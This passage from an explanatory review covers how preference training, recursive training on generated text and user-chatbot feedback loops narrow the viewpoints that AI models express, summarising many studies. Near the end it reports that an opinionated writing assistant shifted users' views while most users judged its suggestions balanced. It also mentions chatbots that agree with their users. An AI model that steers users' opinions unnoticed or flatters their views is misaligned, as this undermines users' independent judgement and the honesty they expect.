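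Think lost 78 per cent on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics, but its answers there still often contradicted one another. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the model was expressing several stances or was merely inconsistent.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trace the narrowing to the base model. They fine-tuned a base model on about a thousand examples, 30 of which taught it the format of a metaphor, and then asked it for metaphors on five other topics. It favoured a single image for each of four topics, although none of these images appeared in the examples. Adding one example with the image the model already favoured raised that image's share to between 48 and 92 per cent of answers. Adding one that compared time to a sandwich had no effect.

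Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify a model's habits but cannot introduce new ones. That is slightly too strong, because the odd image did take hold after five to seven copies. Their evidence also comes from metaphors, which are quite different from political opinions. Still, they found similar convergence in base models through prompting alone, and ratings could not have caused that.

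Post-training amplifies tendencies a model already has. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that larger base models are more diverse than smaller ones, whereas larger post-trained models are less diverse, and that adding post-training examples narrows them further. Ratings may also affect a model indirectly. Some of the sample answers used to train Instruct came from GPT-4, which had already been through preference training, so Instruct could have learned a narrowed range of answers before its own preference training began.

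The effect on minority viewpoints depends on which ideas disappear. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked base and post-trained versions of eight model families for the best way to deal with climate change, using 64 wordings 50 times each. They sorted the answers into 48 topics. In the larger models, post-training multiplied by about 45 the odds that an answer would mention renewable energy, enough to raise a rate of 10 per cent to about 83 per cent. Alternative economic systems and social or political approaches became rarer, as did nuclear energy, although several newer commercial models mentioned nuclear energy more often.

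On poverty and homelessness, post-training led the model to propose teaching people new skills and universal basic income more often, and landlord reform and pension reform less often. The rise in universal basic income suggests that post-training doesn't simply favour the most cautious option. However, prompts that ask for the single best solution leave little room for unusual ones, and the study compared the results with the base model, not with public opinion.

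Some of the diversity that disappears is worthless because it comes from bad answers. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) cites a finding by Shypula and colleagues that a fall in raw diversity need not mean less diversity among the good answers. Karouzos and colleagues checked this on tasks with verifiable answers. When they looked only at correct answers, 83 per cent of the drop in diversity remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38 per cent remained on a programming test. The same check can't be run on topics such as abortion or immigration, where there is no verifiable answer.

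### Matching the split of opinion

The most direct remedy is to change the training goal so that replies split in the same proportions as the raters. Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, so that the model maximises the average of $r(y)-\log\pi(y)$. At the optimum, the probability of each reply is proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, which does not depend on β or the starting model. In the town-centre example, the replies then split 70–30, as the raters did.

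In practice, one of their models began to produce gibberish. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it was choosing from at each step, was above 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard training. A bonus for variety spreads probability to meaningless strings of words too, and almost all possible strings are meaningless. Xiao and colleagues therefore restricted the bonus to answers that the starting model gives with at least a minimum probability. The gap between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's was then 29 per cent smaller than under standard training for one model and 41 per cent smaller for the other. The restriction puts rare views at a disadvantage, because an answer below the minimum gets no bonus and its low starting probability still counts against it.

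Slocum and colleagues keep the pull towards the starting model, which protects fluency, but give variety its own setting, $\alpha$. If a share $p$ of raters prefers an answer in a two-way choice, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{start}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\;p^{1/\alpha} .$$

When $\alpha$ is 1 and the starting probabilities are equal, the replies match the split in the raters' preferences. Lower values gave the best results in their experiments, because quality fell as $\alpha$ rose. One reason may be that disagreement among raters is partly noise. Raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time in the dataset they used, and researchers attribute much of this to random error. Favouring the majority helps to filter out these errors, so full proportionality preserves them along with minority opinions.

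*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) presents a method in which the model learns separately how common each belief is in a group and how to answer in line with a given belief. In tests on small models, standard DPO increasingly disfavoured the answers that the minority preferred, while the new method strengthened each side's preferred answers.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues train chatbots using the worst-group principle from the autocomplete experiment. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, starts with several reward models. It assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, refits the reward models to their new groups, and repeats this until the groups settle. Each later training step improves the language model's answers for whichever group has the lowest reward at that point.

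With a single reward model and ten majority raters for every minority rater, the trained model beat the original in 55 per cent of comparisons when judged by the majority's preferences and 45 per cent when judged by the minority's. With MaxMin-RLHF, the figures were 57.5 and 60 per cent. GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the results, on only 50 test questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about real minorities. *MPO* (2025) adds that this kind of training tends to be unstable and that using several reward models takes a lot of computation.

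In another of their experiments, one group wanted cheerful film reviews and the other wanted short ones, so a short, cheerful review could satisfy both. No single answer can satisfy two groups that want opposite answers to a political question. If each group values only its own answer, and equally strongly, the worst-group rule gives each answer half of the replies, whether the minority makes up 30 per cent of the population or 1 per cent. Defenders of proportional representation would call this a distortion in favour of the minority. The rule protects a view only if the sorting step places the people who hold it in a group of their own.

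### Pluralism within an answer or across answers

A model that matches a 70–30 split still gives each user only one side. Thirty in every hundred users read the case against closing the streets and may never learn that most people disagree with it. Sorensen and colleagues call such a model distributionally pluralistic and describe two alternatives. An Overton-pluralistic model sets out all the reasonable positions in one answer. Its name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerable model answers from whatever perspective the user requests.

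For a person who wants advice on a contested question, the Overton form seems the best of these, because only it shows minority viewpoints to people who did not ask for them. However, someone must decide which positions are reasonable, and giving a poorly supported position equal space creates false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each position has, though they note that models struggled to do this. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single small model that learned to give answers in the Overton form directly, whereas an earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to merge their answers.

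Steering leaves the choice with the user, who may never request an unfamiliar perspective. A model asked to speak for a group can also reduce its members to a stereotype. Distributional pluralism suits simulated surveys better than advice, and it requires a reference population. A view held by 5 per cent of the world may be the majority view in one country, so a developer has to choose between the two populations before deciding what share would represent that view faithfully. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask researchers to name the people whose judgements define success, and note that Overton-style answers for particular groups remain a research gap.

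### Answers that raters never see

Remedies that rely on ratings depend on which answers the raters see, and preference training makes those answers less varied. In the town-centre example with a β of 0.1, a rater who reads four new answers from the trained model has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of seeing the minority's view. If developers collect the next ratings on these answers, they create a feedback loop in which the new data contain almost no sign that anyone holds that view. Raters who use chatbots may also move towards the chatbots' opinions, which would skew the ratings further.

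Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how far ordinary chatbot answers fall short of what people want. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose between prepared answers to everyday requests, such as travel tips or help with writing. Some answers leaned towards traditional or secular values, some towards security or self-expression, and some were balanced. People's choices varied widely in every country. In English, all 21 language models gave mainly secular and self-expressive answers, and the range of their answers covered only 41 per cent of the human scores.

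Asking for more answers barely helped. Only 15 per cent of sets of four independent answers contained at least one with traditional values. Zhang and colleagues then told a model to write four answers together that represent diverse values, so that each answer made similar ones less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 per cent, and the share with a security-minded answer rose from 30 to 53 per cent.

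They then fine-tuned models towards each set of values. Models trained on independent answers did little better than chance against the originals, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Those trained on the varied answers from one model won about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. GPT-4o took the place of the human raters and also judged the comparisons, so the result shows that the varied answers contained the information needed for training, but not whether real people would be happier with the models.

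Zhang and colleagues used the method to build the Community Alignment dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see how opinion divides on a question, whereas older datasets recorded a single vote. Such data are expensive, with pay of 28 to 90 dollars an hour, and a developer who fits one pooled reward to them will again average out the minority's preferences.

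Prompting for variety is also limited, because it brings out only what the model can already write. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) tested such prompting on teaching materials and found that the leading models' output was still 27 per cent more alike in meaning than human work.

### Minority answers that ought to lose

Some minority answers are false or dangerous. If 30 per cent of raters prefer an answer with the wrong dose of a painkiller, a model that matches the raters will give the wrong dose in 30 per cent of its replies. Sorensen and colleagues therefore propose pluralism only for questions with several reasonable answers, not for those with a verifiable one. Peter and colleagues also accept that post-training should remove some material, since a model that put variety first would bring back toxic content.

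This is a good argument against matching raters on every question, but it doesn't justify standard preference training, which has no test for truth or harm. If 70 per cent of raters preferred the wrong dose, the same formula would result in the model giving the right dose in only one reply in 4,800. In a milder example from Slocum and colleagues, 60 per cent of raters favour one approach to geometry problems and 40 per cent favour another, and the model keeps trying the popular approach on a problem that only the other approach can solve.

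Developers could first exclude answers on grounds of evidence or harm, under published rules, and then preserve the split of opinion among the answers that remain. People will dispute which answers should be excluded, and Peter and colleagues admit that they cannot say who should have the authority to decide. But people whose view is excluded could read the rule and argue against it, while a user who asks a chatbot one question has no way of knowing that an answer appears only once in 4,800 replies.

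## Models trained on text that other models wrote

People publish much of what chatbots write, and developers collect training text from the web, so a view that has become rare in chatbots' replies can become rarer still in the next models. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites a projection that up to 74 per cent of newly indexed web pages may contain text that AI wrote or altered. Model collapse is the loss of rare content, and later of quality, when developers train models repeatedly on generated data. Chance alone can start it, even without feedback from raters or users' clicks.

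### Why rare views go first

Suppose 1 per cent of the texts on a subject express a certain view, and a developer trains a model on a random sample of 100 texts. Each text lacks the view with probability 0.99, so the whole sample lacks it with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. If the sample lacks the view, even a model that copies its training text in perfect proportion will never express it, and neither will a later model trained only on the first model's output. For a view found in 60 per cent of texts, the chance that the sample lacks it is below one in 10³⁹.

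A view that survives the first sample may have a different share afterwards. If three of the 100 texts contain it, the next sample starts from 3 per cent. Perfect copying gives no view an advantage, so the view's average share across many such chains of models stays at 1 per cent, but each chain drifts until only one view remains. The 1 per cent view has disappeared by the second sample in 53 per cent of chains and by the tenth in roughly 84 per cent. Eventually it dies out in 99 chains out of 100 and replaces every other view in the remaining one. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that a view's chance of ending up as the only one left equals its original share.

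A larger sample is less likely to miss the 1 per cent view, but it can still miss rarer ones. In a million texts, the 1 per cent view would appear about 10,000 times, while a view found in one text per million would again have a 37 per cent chance of being absent. Developers now train on trillions of words, so on widely discussed subjects only very rare views are at risk of being lost by chance. Less rare views are still at risk on subjects with few texts, such as a local planning dispute that may have produced only a hundred.

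Real models also favour common views when they copy, and a larger sample does not correct this bias. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) points to temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours likely words. If temperature acted on whole views, a setting of 0.5 would square their shares before rescaling them, and a view at 1 per cent would fall to about 0.01 per cent in one round. Temperature acts on one word at a time, so this figure shows only the direction of the effect. Preference training also strengthens the common view whenever raters favour it.

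New human text can bring back a lost view. The table assumes that copying is perfect and that 1 per cent of human writers still hold the view.

| Fresh human texts in each sample of 100 | Chance that a late sample lacks the view |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 10 | about 67% |
| 50 | about 42% |
| 100 | 37% |

With ten human texts in every sample, the view can no longer disappear permanently, although two models in three never learn it. Human text also limits the damage from biased copying. Even if models suppressed the view completely, the ten human texts would keep its average share at 0.1 per cent, a tenth of its earlier level.

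### Replacing human text or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues made the danger widely known with an experiment on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on a collection of Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size by continuing passages from those articles, trained the next version on that dataset, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov's team distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses the rare parts of the original text, from late collapse, in which its output hardly resembles the original. When they kept a random 10 per cent of the original text in every round, performance declined only slightly.

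Shumailov and colleagues warn that rare events often matter to marginalised groups, but they measured perplexity (how badly a model predicts the original articles) and did not track viewpoints. They also generated text by searching for likely continuations instead of drawing them at random, which favours common content from the start.

Their main test discarded all the human text after the first round. Developers don't do this. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when generated text is added to the old text instead. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, and each model wrote a new set of stories as large as the original. When each new set replaced the previous one, prediction error rose with every generation. When the sets accumulated, the error stayed level or fell. The amount of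 text does not explain the difference, because error also rose, though more slowly, when they replaced the old stories with ever larger generated sets. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so this test used no human text.

The mathematics of a simple linear model shows why accumulation helps. If each generation replaces the data, it adds the same amount of error as the one before, and after $n$ generations the error is $n$ times the original. If the data accumulate, generation $i$ supplies only one part in $i$ of the pool, and the error it adds shrinks with the square of that fraction:

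$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.64 .$$

The error therefore never exceeds 1.64 times its original size, even though the human share of the pool shrinks towards zero. The same series applies to the sampling example if the pool starts with 100 human texts, one of which expresses the rare view, and each generation learns from the whole pool and adds 100 texts. The human text is never deleted, so the view cannot vanish from the pool. Its share drifts less with each generation and, across repeated runs, ends up averaging 1 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points.

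Rare content can disappear even when the average error stays bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image generators on 200,000 photographs of faces. When training data accumulated, the generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer appeared.

### What remains in dispute

Part of the disagreement is over the definition of model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one test, a face generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the test called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser's group said the model had not collapsed because the error had stopped rising.

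Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the accumulation study, expect no catastrophic failure as long as developers keep adding to their data. They calculate that the number of generations before only one outcome is left is proportional to the amount of data times its entropy. At the scale of the web, developers could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse begin. But a rare view could disappear much sooner, as in the sampling example, where the 1 per cent view could be gone long before only one view was left. Schaeffer and colleagues also predict that real rare content will be lost, though they cannot say how much or how fast.

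Other researchers are less optimistic about average performance too. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulation only delays collapse, along with a result by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists when developers mix real and generated data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that models trained on accumulated data still do worse than models trained on real data alone. Xie and Hu report that mixing is safe only while the generated share stays below a limit that depends on the task. These findings do not contradict the bound of 1.64, which still allows an error 64 per cent larger than it would have been. Neither group has shown that rare views survive under realistic conditions.

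The practical remedy is to keep human text in the training data. The large developers already hold archives from before chatbots became common, which preserve the minority viewpoints of their time. But these archives contain nothing about a question that arose last year, or a position that a few people have only just worked out, so developers also need new human writing. Watermarks and detection software could help them find it by filtering out generated text. However, *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a kind of model influence that this filtering would miss. A journalist may ask a chatbot for the best films of all time and then write an article about them unaided. Detection software would correctly classify the article as human-written, although its list of films came from the model.

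### When the common answers are cheaper

That journalist chose the chatbot because it was quicker than watching films or asking critics. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models this choice. Peterson defines knowledge collapse as a narrowing of the knowledge people use, which can happen even if AI models stop getting worse. His example, as The Decoder reports it, is the question of what causes inflation. If a chatbot answers "monetary policy", the answer isn't fabricated, but a reader who looks no further won't learn about the other causes.

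In Peterson's model, the truth is a bell-shaped curve with thick tails. In each round, people choose between a full-price sample from the whole curve and a discounted, AI-assisted sample from its middle. In one setting, the AI leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre, which would be about 45 per cent of a normal curve. Public knowledge is estimated from the 100 most recent samples, and Peterson measures collapse as the distance between that estimate and the truth. In his default setting, public beliefs end up 2.3 times further from the truth with a 20 per cent discount on the AI source than with no discount.

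People in the model can resist the narrowing, because those who find the tails valuable may keep seeking them out. With a stable population, the distance from the truth does not keep growing. It jumps when new generations replace old ones, plausibly because people who have only seen the narrowed record see less value in searching beyond it. Peterson found that it makes little difference whether generations change every 3 rounds or every 20.

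Peterson's figure of 2.3 comes from a simulation, and nobody has measured the discount that real chatbots offer on real questions. The model also assumes a true distribution that the public should recover. On a contested question, that distribution would have to represent the range of positions people hold, and distance from it would mean lost variety rather than error.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) assumes that a person who works something out also adds a little to general knowledge, as a doctor does with a difficult diagnosis. AI advice replaces that effort without adding to general knowledge, which can therefore shrink. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that collapse occurs in this model only if people reduce their effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs. The model concerns the amount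 of general knowledge, which could shrink without any particular viewpoint disappearing.

Castro, Gao and Martin consider people who know what they want to say and use a chatbot to say it faster. A user can accept the default draft or spend time explaining what should be different. In a summary titled *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, Gao (2024) compares a journalist who writes in a plain news style and takes the first draft to a satirist who has to steer the chatbot at length. Users who accept the default end up with similar text. If the next model is trained on that text, users' choices and the training reinforce each other in what Gao calls a homogenisation "death spiral".

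A simplified example with invented numbers shows which users lose out when developers exclude unusual positions. The default text sits at 0 on a line, and a user's loss is the square of the distance between the text and the user's own position. Users can explain their position to get a better match, but the effort adds 1 to their loss. A user at 0.5 accepts the default and loses 0.25. A user at 3 would lose 9 by accepting it, so this user explains, gets the right text and loses only 1. If the developer blocks everything beyond 2, the user at 0.5 is unaffected, but the closest text available to the user at 3 is at 2. That user now loses 2 in total, 1 for the mismatch and 1 for the effort.

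In the full model, the majority gains a little from such censoring, because an AI with a narrower range predicts common preferences better. Gao reports that the harm to users with unusual preferences outweighs this gain, so the population as a whole is worse off. A politically biased chatbot, by contrast, remains useful to most people, who keep using it to save time even if they know about the bias, so their combined output shifts in its direction. Gao suggests making it easier for users to express their preferences, for instance through standing instructions. This would do less for users without a settled opinion, who have nothing to put in such instructions.

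### Several models instead of one

Models trained on web text learn from one another's output as well as their own. Different models might preserve different things, so one could supply what another loses. Hodel and West (2025) tested this in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* by dividing a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. After training, every copy generated new text, which they pooled, shuffled and divided equally among the copies for the next round of training. They ran the test for ten rounds with two families of models and measured perplexity on human-written articles.

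A single model did best at first because it had all the data. It then deteriorated quickly, whereas the group of sixteen started badly and improved. Averaged over the ten rounds, four models gave the best result in both families. With a larger model of about 350 million parameters, the single model collapsed more severely and the best number of models rose to sixteen. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original text in each round helped the single model most but barely changed the best number of models.

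Sampling luck explains little of the benefit of dividing the data among several models. Suppose one text in a pool of 100 expresses the rare view. A single model that copies its data in proportion will leave the view out of its next 100 texts 36.6 per cent of the time. If four models take 25 texts each, the view makes up 4 per cent of one model's data, and that model will leave it out of its next 25 texts with probability $0.96^{25}$, or 36.0 per cent. With twenty models the figure is still 32.8 per cent. Hodel and West suggest instead that a model learns little from text that matches what it would have written anyway, but that the same text can correct the errors of a model with different training. Dividing the data also leaves each model with less bad text to learn from in later rounds.

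The experiment shows that several models can preserve the ability to predict ordinary encyclopaedia text, but not that they preserve more viewpoints. Hodel and West use Hill–Shannon diversity to count the models rather than the claims those models make. When the models are weighted equally, the index equals the number of models. Counting the claims in chatbots' answers from one version to the next would test more directly whether viewpoints are preserved.

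Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, found that models trained this way picked up concepts missing from their own training data but also came to perform more alike on shared tasks. A view found in only one developer's data could therefore spread to other models, even as the differences between the models shrank.

The number of models also matters less than where their text comes from, and adding models would give no protection if none of them had even an indirect connection to human writing. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, draw an arrow from each source to every model that learns from it. In their example, one model learns only from its own output and collapses. A second model learns from the first and from a stable source, but it also collapses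 because the first keeps passing errors to it. Models whose sources all trace back to stable data keep their error under control, even if they never see human text directly.

Hodel and West split their text at random, so their models differed only by chance. Splitting it by community would protect rare views better. Suppose 1 per cent of all texts express a view, and all of those come from a community that writes 10 per cent of the texts. The view then appears in 10 per cent of the community's texts, so a model trained on 100 of them would miss it only about once in 38,000 times. Hodel and West propose subsidies for models that draw on less common data or serve minority communities, and suggest monitoring how similar the leading models are. A community's model can preserve the view for its members, but people outside the community will encounter it only if they use the model or read what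 it helps to write.

### A model for each writer

Developers can take the separation further and adapt the model to every user. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, studied this mathematically for writing style. In their framework a style is a set of shares, such as how often an author uses each of several constructions. Author $i$ has a current style $p_i$ and a preferred style $r_i$ that never changes. At each step the author moves some way towards a mixture of the preferred style and the model's style $q_i$:

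$$(1-\lambda)\,r_i+\lambda\,q_i ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the pressure to conform to the model. The model then learns from what the authors write. A setting $\rho$ fixes how much of that feedback comes from the author who uses it, with the rest coming from the whole population. If all authors have the same $\lambda$, the difference between any two of them settles at this fraction of the difference between their preferred styles:

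$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\rho\lambda} .$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.8 and one model for everyone, authors keep 20 per cent of their differences. They keep 33 per cent if half the feedback is personal, and all of them if all of it is. Retraining a shared model on the authors' text changes the style they converge on, but they end up just as far apart as they would with a fixed model. Imitating a shared model is therefore enough to cause homogenisation here, even without a feedback loop.

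Thejaswi and colleagues also simulated 100 authors with ten features of style for 200 steps, and repeated this 100 times. They measured diversity as the average difference between pairs of authors (the Jensen–Shannon divergence), where 0 means that all authors write alike. At step 200, diversity was about 0.057 when all the feedback came from the population and 0.171 when it all came from the individual author. The settings were illustrative and not estimated from real writers, so this threefold difference does not predict how much personalised chatbots would affect diversity.

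Writers may also conform more than is good for them as a group. In an extension of the model, writers gain from sounding like the standard, lose from abandoning their own style, and value being different from one another. A writer who conforms makes everyone else less distinctive, but has no reason to take that effect into account. Thejaswi and colleagues derive a case in which each writer rationally chooses to conform, although the group would be best off if nobody did. If the reward for conforming is twice the value of distinctiveness, and the loss from abandoning one's own style equals the value of distinctiveness, each writer gives up half of what makes their style distinctive, and diversity, measured by squared distances, falls to a quarter of its best level.

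All of this concerns style rather than opinion. Two people can argue for opposite policies in identical prose, so adapting a model to a writer's sentence length does not help preserve that writer's political views. The result also depends on writers' preferred styles staying fixed however long they use the model. Like the fresh human text in the sampling example, these fixed preferences supply variety that the loop cannot remove. Opinions are less likely to stay fixed, because a chatbot that agrees with its user, or argues well against them, may change the user's opinion.

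## Users and a chatbot that learn from each other

If a chatbot changes what its users think, and its developers then train it on what those users write and prefer, the feedback loop involves people's beliefs as well as their text, whereas model collapse can occur without anyone changing their mind. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this feedback loop will eventually lead a population to agree on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change. They call this lock-in, a state in which one belief dominates and persists while the alternatives fade or disappear.

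### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a gardener finds dead bees after using a new pesticide and tells a chatbot that the pesticide kills bees. The developers train the next version on such conversations, and the new version tells the gardener that the pesticide probably kills bees. The gardener takes this as a second opinion and repeats the claim more confidently, and the developers train on that too. The only evidence is still the first few dead bees, which the gardener has counted twice because the chatbot only appears to be an independent source. Developers make a similar mistake when they treat users' preferences as if the chatbot had not influenced them.

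Qiu and colleagues model this with one chatbot and $N-1$ users who don't talk to each other. All of them estimate the same unknown number. Each user makes noisy observations and holds an estimate with a confidence equal to one divided by its variance. To combine two estimates, they average them in proportion to their confidence and add the confidences, which is correct if the sources are independent. The chatbot gives each user's confidence a weight $\lambda_1$, which represents the strength of preference training, and each user gives the chatbot's confidence a weight $\lambda_2$. A weight of 1 means the other party's confidence counts in full, and a weight of 0 means it is ignored.

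If every user becomes more confident by one unit, the chatbot's confidence rises by $(N-1)\lambda_1$, and each user's confidence then rises by $\lambda_2$ times that amount. One trip round the loop therefore multiplies the extra confidence by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. Lock-in occurs if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1 .$$

When $N$ is 101, there are 100 users, so the product of the two weights only has to exceed 0.01. If the weights are equal, each must exceed 0.1. The table shows a simplified case in which each of the 100 users makes one observation, worth one unit of confidence.

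| Both trust weights | Multiplier per trip | Each user's confidence after 16 trips | Differences between users that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 5 | 20% |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 17 | 6% |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 117 | 0.9% |

With weights of 0.09, confidence levels off at 5.3 units and users permanently keep about a fifth of their differences. With weights of 0.11, each user ends up more confident than all 100 observations together could justify, and the differences keep shrinking towards zero.

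In the full model, users keep making observations, so their evidence grows at a steady rate. Above the threshold, however, confidence inside the loop grows exponentially, so each new observation counts for less than the one before. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group reaches the true value with probability 1 at or below the threshold and with probability 0 above it.

The theorem doesn't determine how far from the truth the group will end up, and the distance may be small. With weights of 0.11, the group in the table settles on the plain average of its 100 observations, which is the best estimate possible from them. Its typical error is a tenth of that of a single observation. But the group loses its differences and its ability to correct itself later. On a contested question the differences matter more, because there may be no single true value. For example, a fuel tax costs a rural driver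 more than a city cyclist, so the average of their experiences doesn't describe either of them.

Qiu and colleagues warn that trust may fall as a group grows, which would make the threshold harder to cross in a large population than it looks. They suggest that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private talk with five friends. If the chatbot gives each user a weight of $1/(N-1)$, the number of users cancels out and the condition becomes $\lambda_2>1$, so lock-in would require users to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues don't estimate either weight for a real chatbot. Their model also leaves out factors that they say work against lock-in, such as fact-checking and knowledge that AI systems gain independently of people.

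### A hundred simulated users

To see how the loop might work with opinions expressed in words, Qiu and colleagues set up 100 agents and one authority, all running on the small model GPT-4.1-Nano. They took four questions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. One was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not stepping down after her second cancer diagnosis. The others concerned the quality of public discourse since 2016, population decline, and the Citizens United ruling on campaign spending. In each round, the authority read the agents' beliefs and answered the agents, who then restated their beliefs in fewer than ten words. The instructions described the authority as an expert, although its beliefs came from the agents.

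Another model placed every belief on a scale from 0 to 1 between two opposed positions. On the Ginsburg question, the agents began in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. The groups ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four questions, and the pattern held across eight runs.

Double counting alone can't explain why these groups moved to the ends of the scale. In the mathematical model, the loop inflates confidence but averages the estimates, so an evenly split group would end in the middle. The instructions may have been one cause. They barred agents from calling the issue complex and required them to take an "unambiguous stance". They also required the authority to adopt one existing belief, so it had no way to report that a tenth of the group disagreed. The groups may also have drifted towards opinions the model already favoured, since every agent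 was a copy of the same model. A control run in which the same agents restate their beliefs without an authority would show how much of the movement the loop caused.

### What people wrote to ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a dataset of conversations on a site that gave people access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The dataset holds 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over about a year. They extracted 5.4 million concepts from the messages and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad groups near the root. They focused on the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion, which they call value-laden.

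Their main measure, lineage diversity, takes random pairs of concepts and asks how much of the tree lies between them. If the whole tree contains $|T|$ concepts and the smallest branch that includes both members of a pair contains $|T_{uv}|$, then

$$D = 1-\frac{\log\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,|T|/|T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |T|} .$$

The score is 1 if no pair shares any branch smaller than the whole tree, and 0 if all the concepts are identical.

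Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. When the researchers counted all concepts, diversity fell for both models. But the trend for GPT-3.5-turbo turned upwards once they removed 97,809 templated conversations, most of which probably came from software using the site as a free service.

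Qiu and colleagues also looked for breaks in the trend on the days when the site switched to a new version of a model. Such a break can hint that the switch caused the change, since most other influences change smoothly. The slope of value-laden diversity turned downwards at all three switches for which they had data. At the last GPT-3.5-turbo switch, however, one alternative measure showed an upward turn.

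Finally, they followed the most active 1 per cent of users and tested whether a person's diversity fell as version changes accumulated, after allowing for time, language and habits of use. They ran six regressions with different measures and filters. All six coefficients were negative, but only two were significant (p = 0.030 and 0.035), and neither would pass the standard Bonferroni correction for six tests. Both came from measures that the researchers had chosen as secondary because those measures ignore the structure of the tree. The regression with the main measure, which covered 181 users, had a p-value of 0.07. The six regressions draw on overlapping data, so their agreement in sign is weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

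Even a clear fall in the measure would leave the hypothesis in doubt, because people's messages don't always show what they believe. A person who asks for help with translating a sermon mentions religion without revealing a view of it. Supporters and opponents of abortion also use the same concepts, so the measure tracks the variety of subjects, not of positions. It would fall if people stopped writing about nine of ten political subjects, even if they still disagreed about the tenth as strongly as before.

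The mix of uses also changes. Users may keep the stronger model for demanding work and use the cheaper one for other tasks, and a new version may attract people with different needs. Qiu and colleagues control for some of this in their regressions on individual users, but they say they aren't certain why the breaks occur. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its training on recent human text. In a lay summary on the conference website, Qiu and colleagues suggest that the interaction "could be subtly making our collective thoughts more uniform". Their limitations section supports a more modest claim, that the loop is worth testing in randomised experiments.

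### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Randomised experiments have tested part of the loop, the influence of AI on its users. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third, the control group, wrote alone. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced, including more than half of those who disagreed with them.

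The posts shifted by about 0.5 standard deviations, while their writers' opinions, as measured by the survey, shifted by about 0.2. Developers who train a model on such posts would therefore see more agreement with the assistant than its users feel. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) points to another source of this error. In that study, 1,501 British adults gave their views on political propositions, a chatbot wrote each view up as a paragraph, and participants were invited to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They changed only 23 per cent of the paragraphs, mostly in minor ways. Some paragraphs may have needed no editing, but all of them would enter the next training set in the chatbot's wording and under a person's name.

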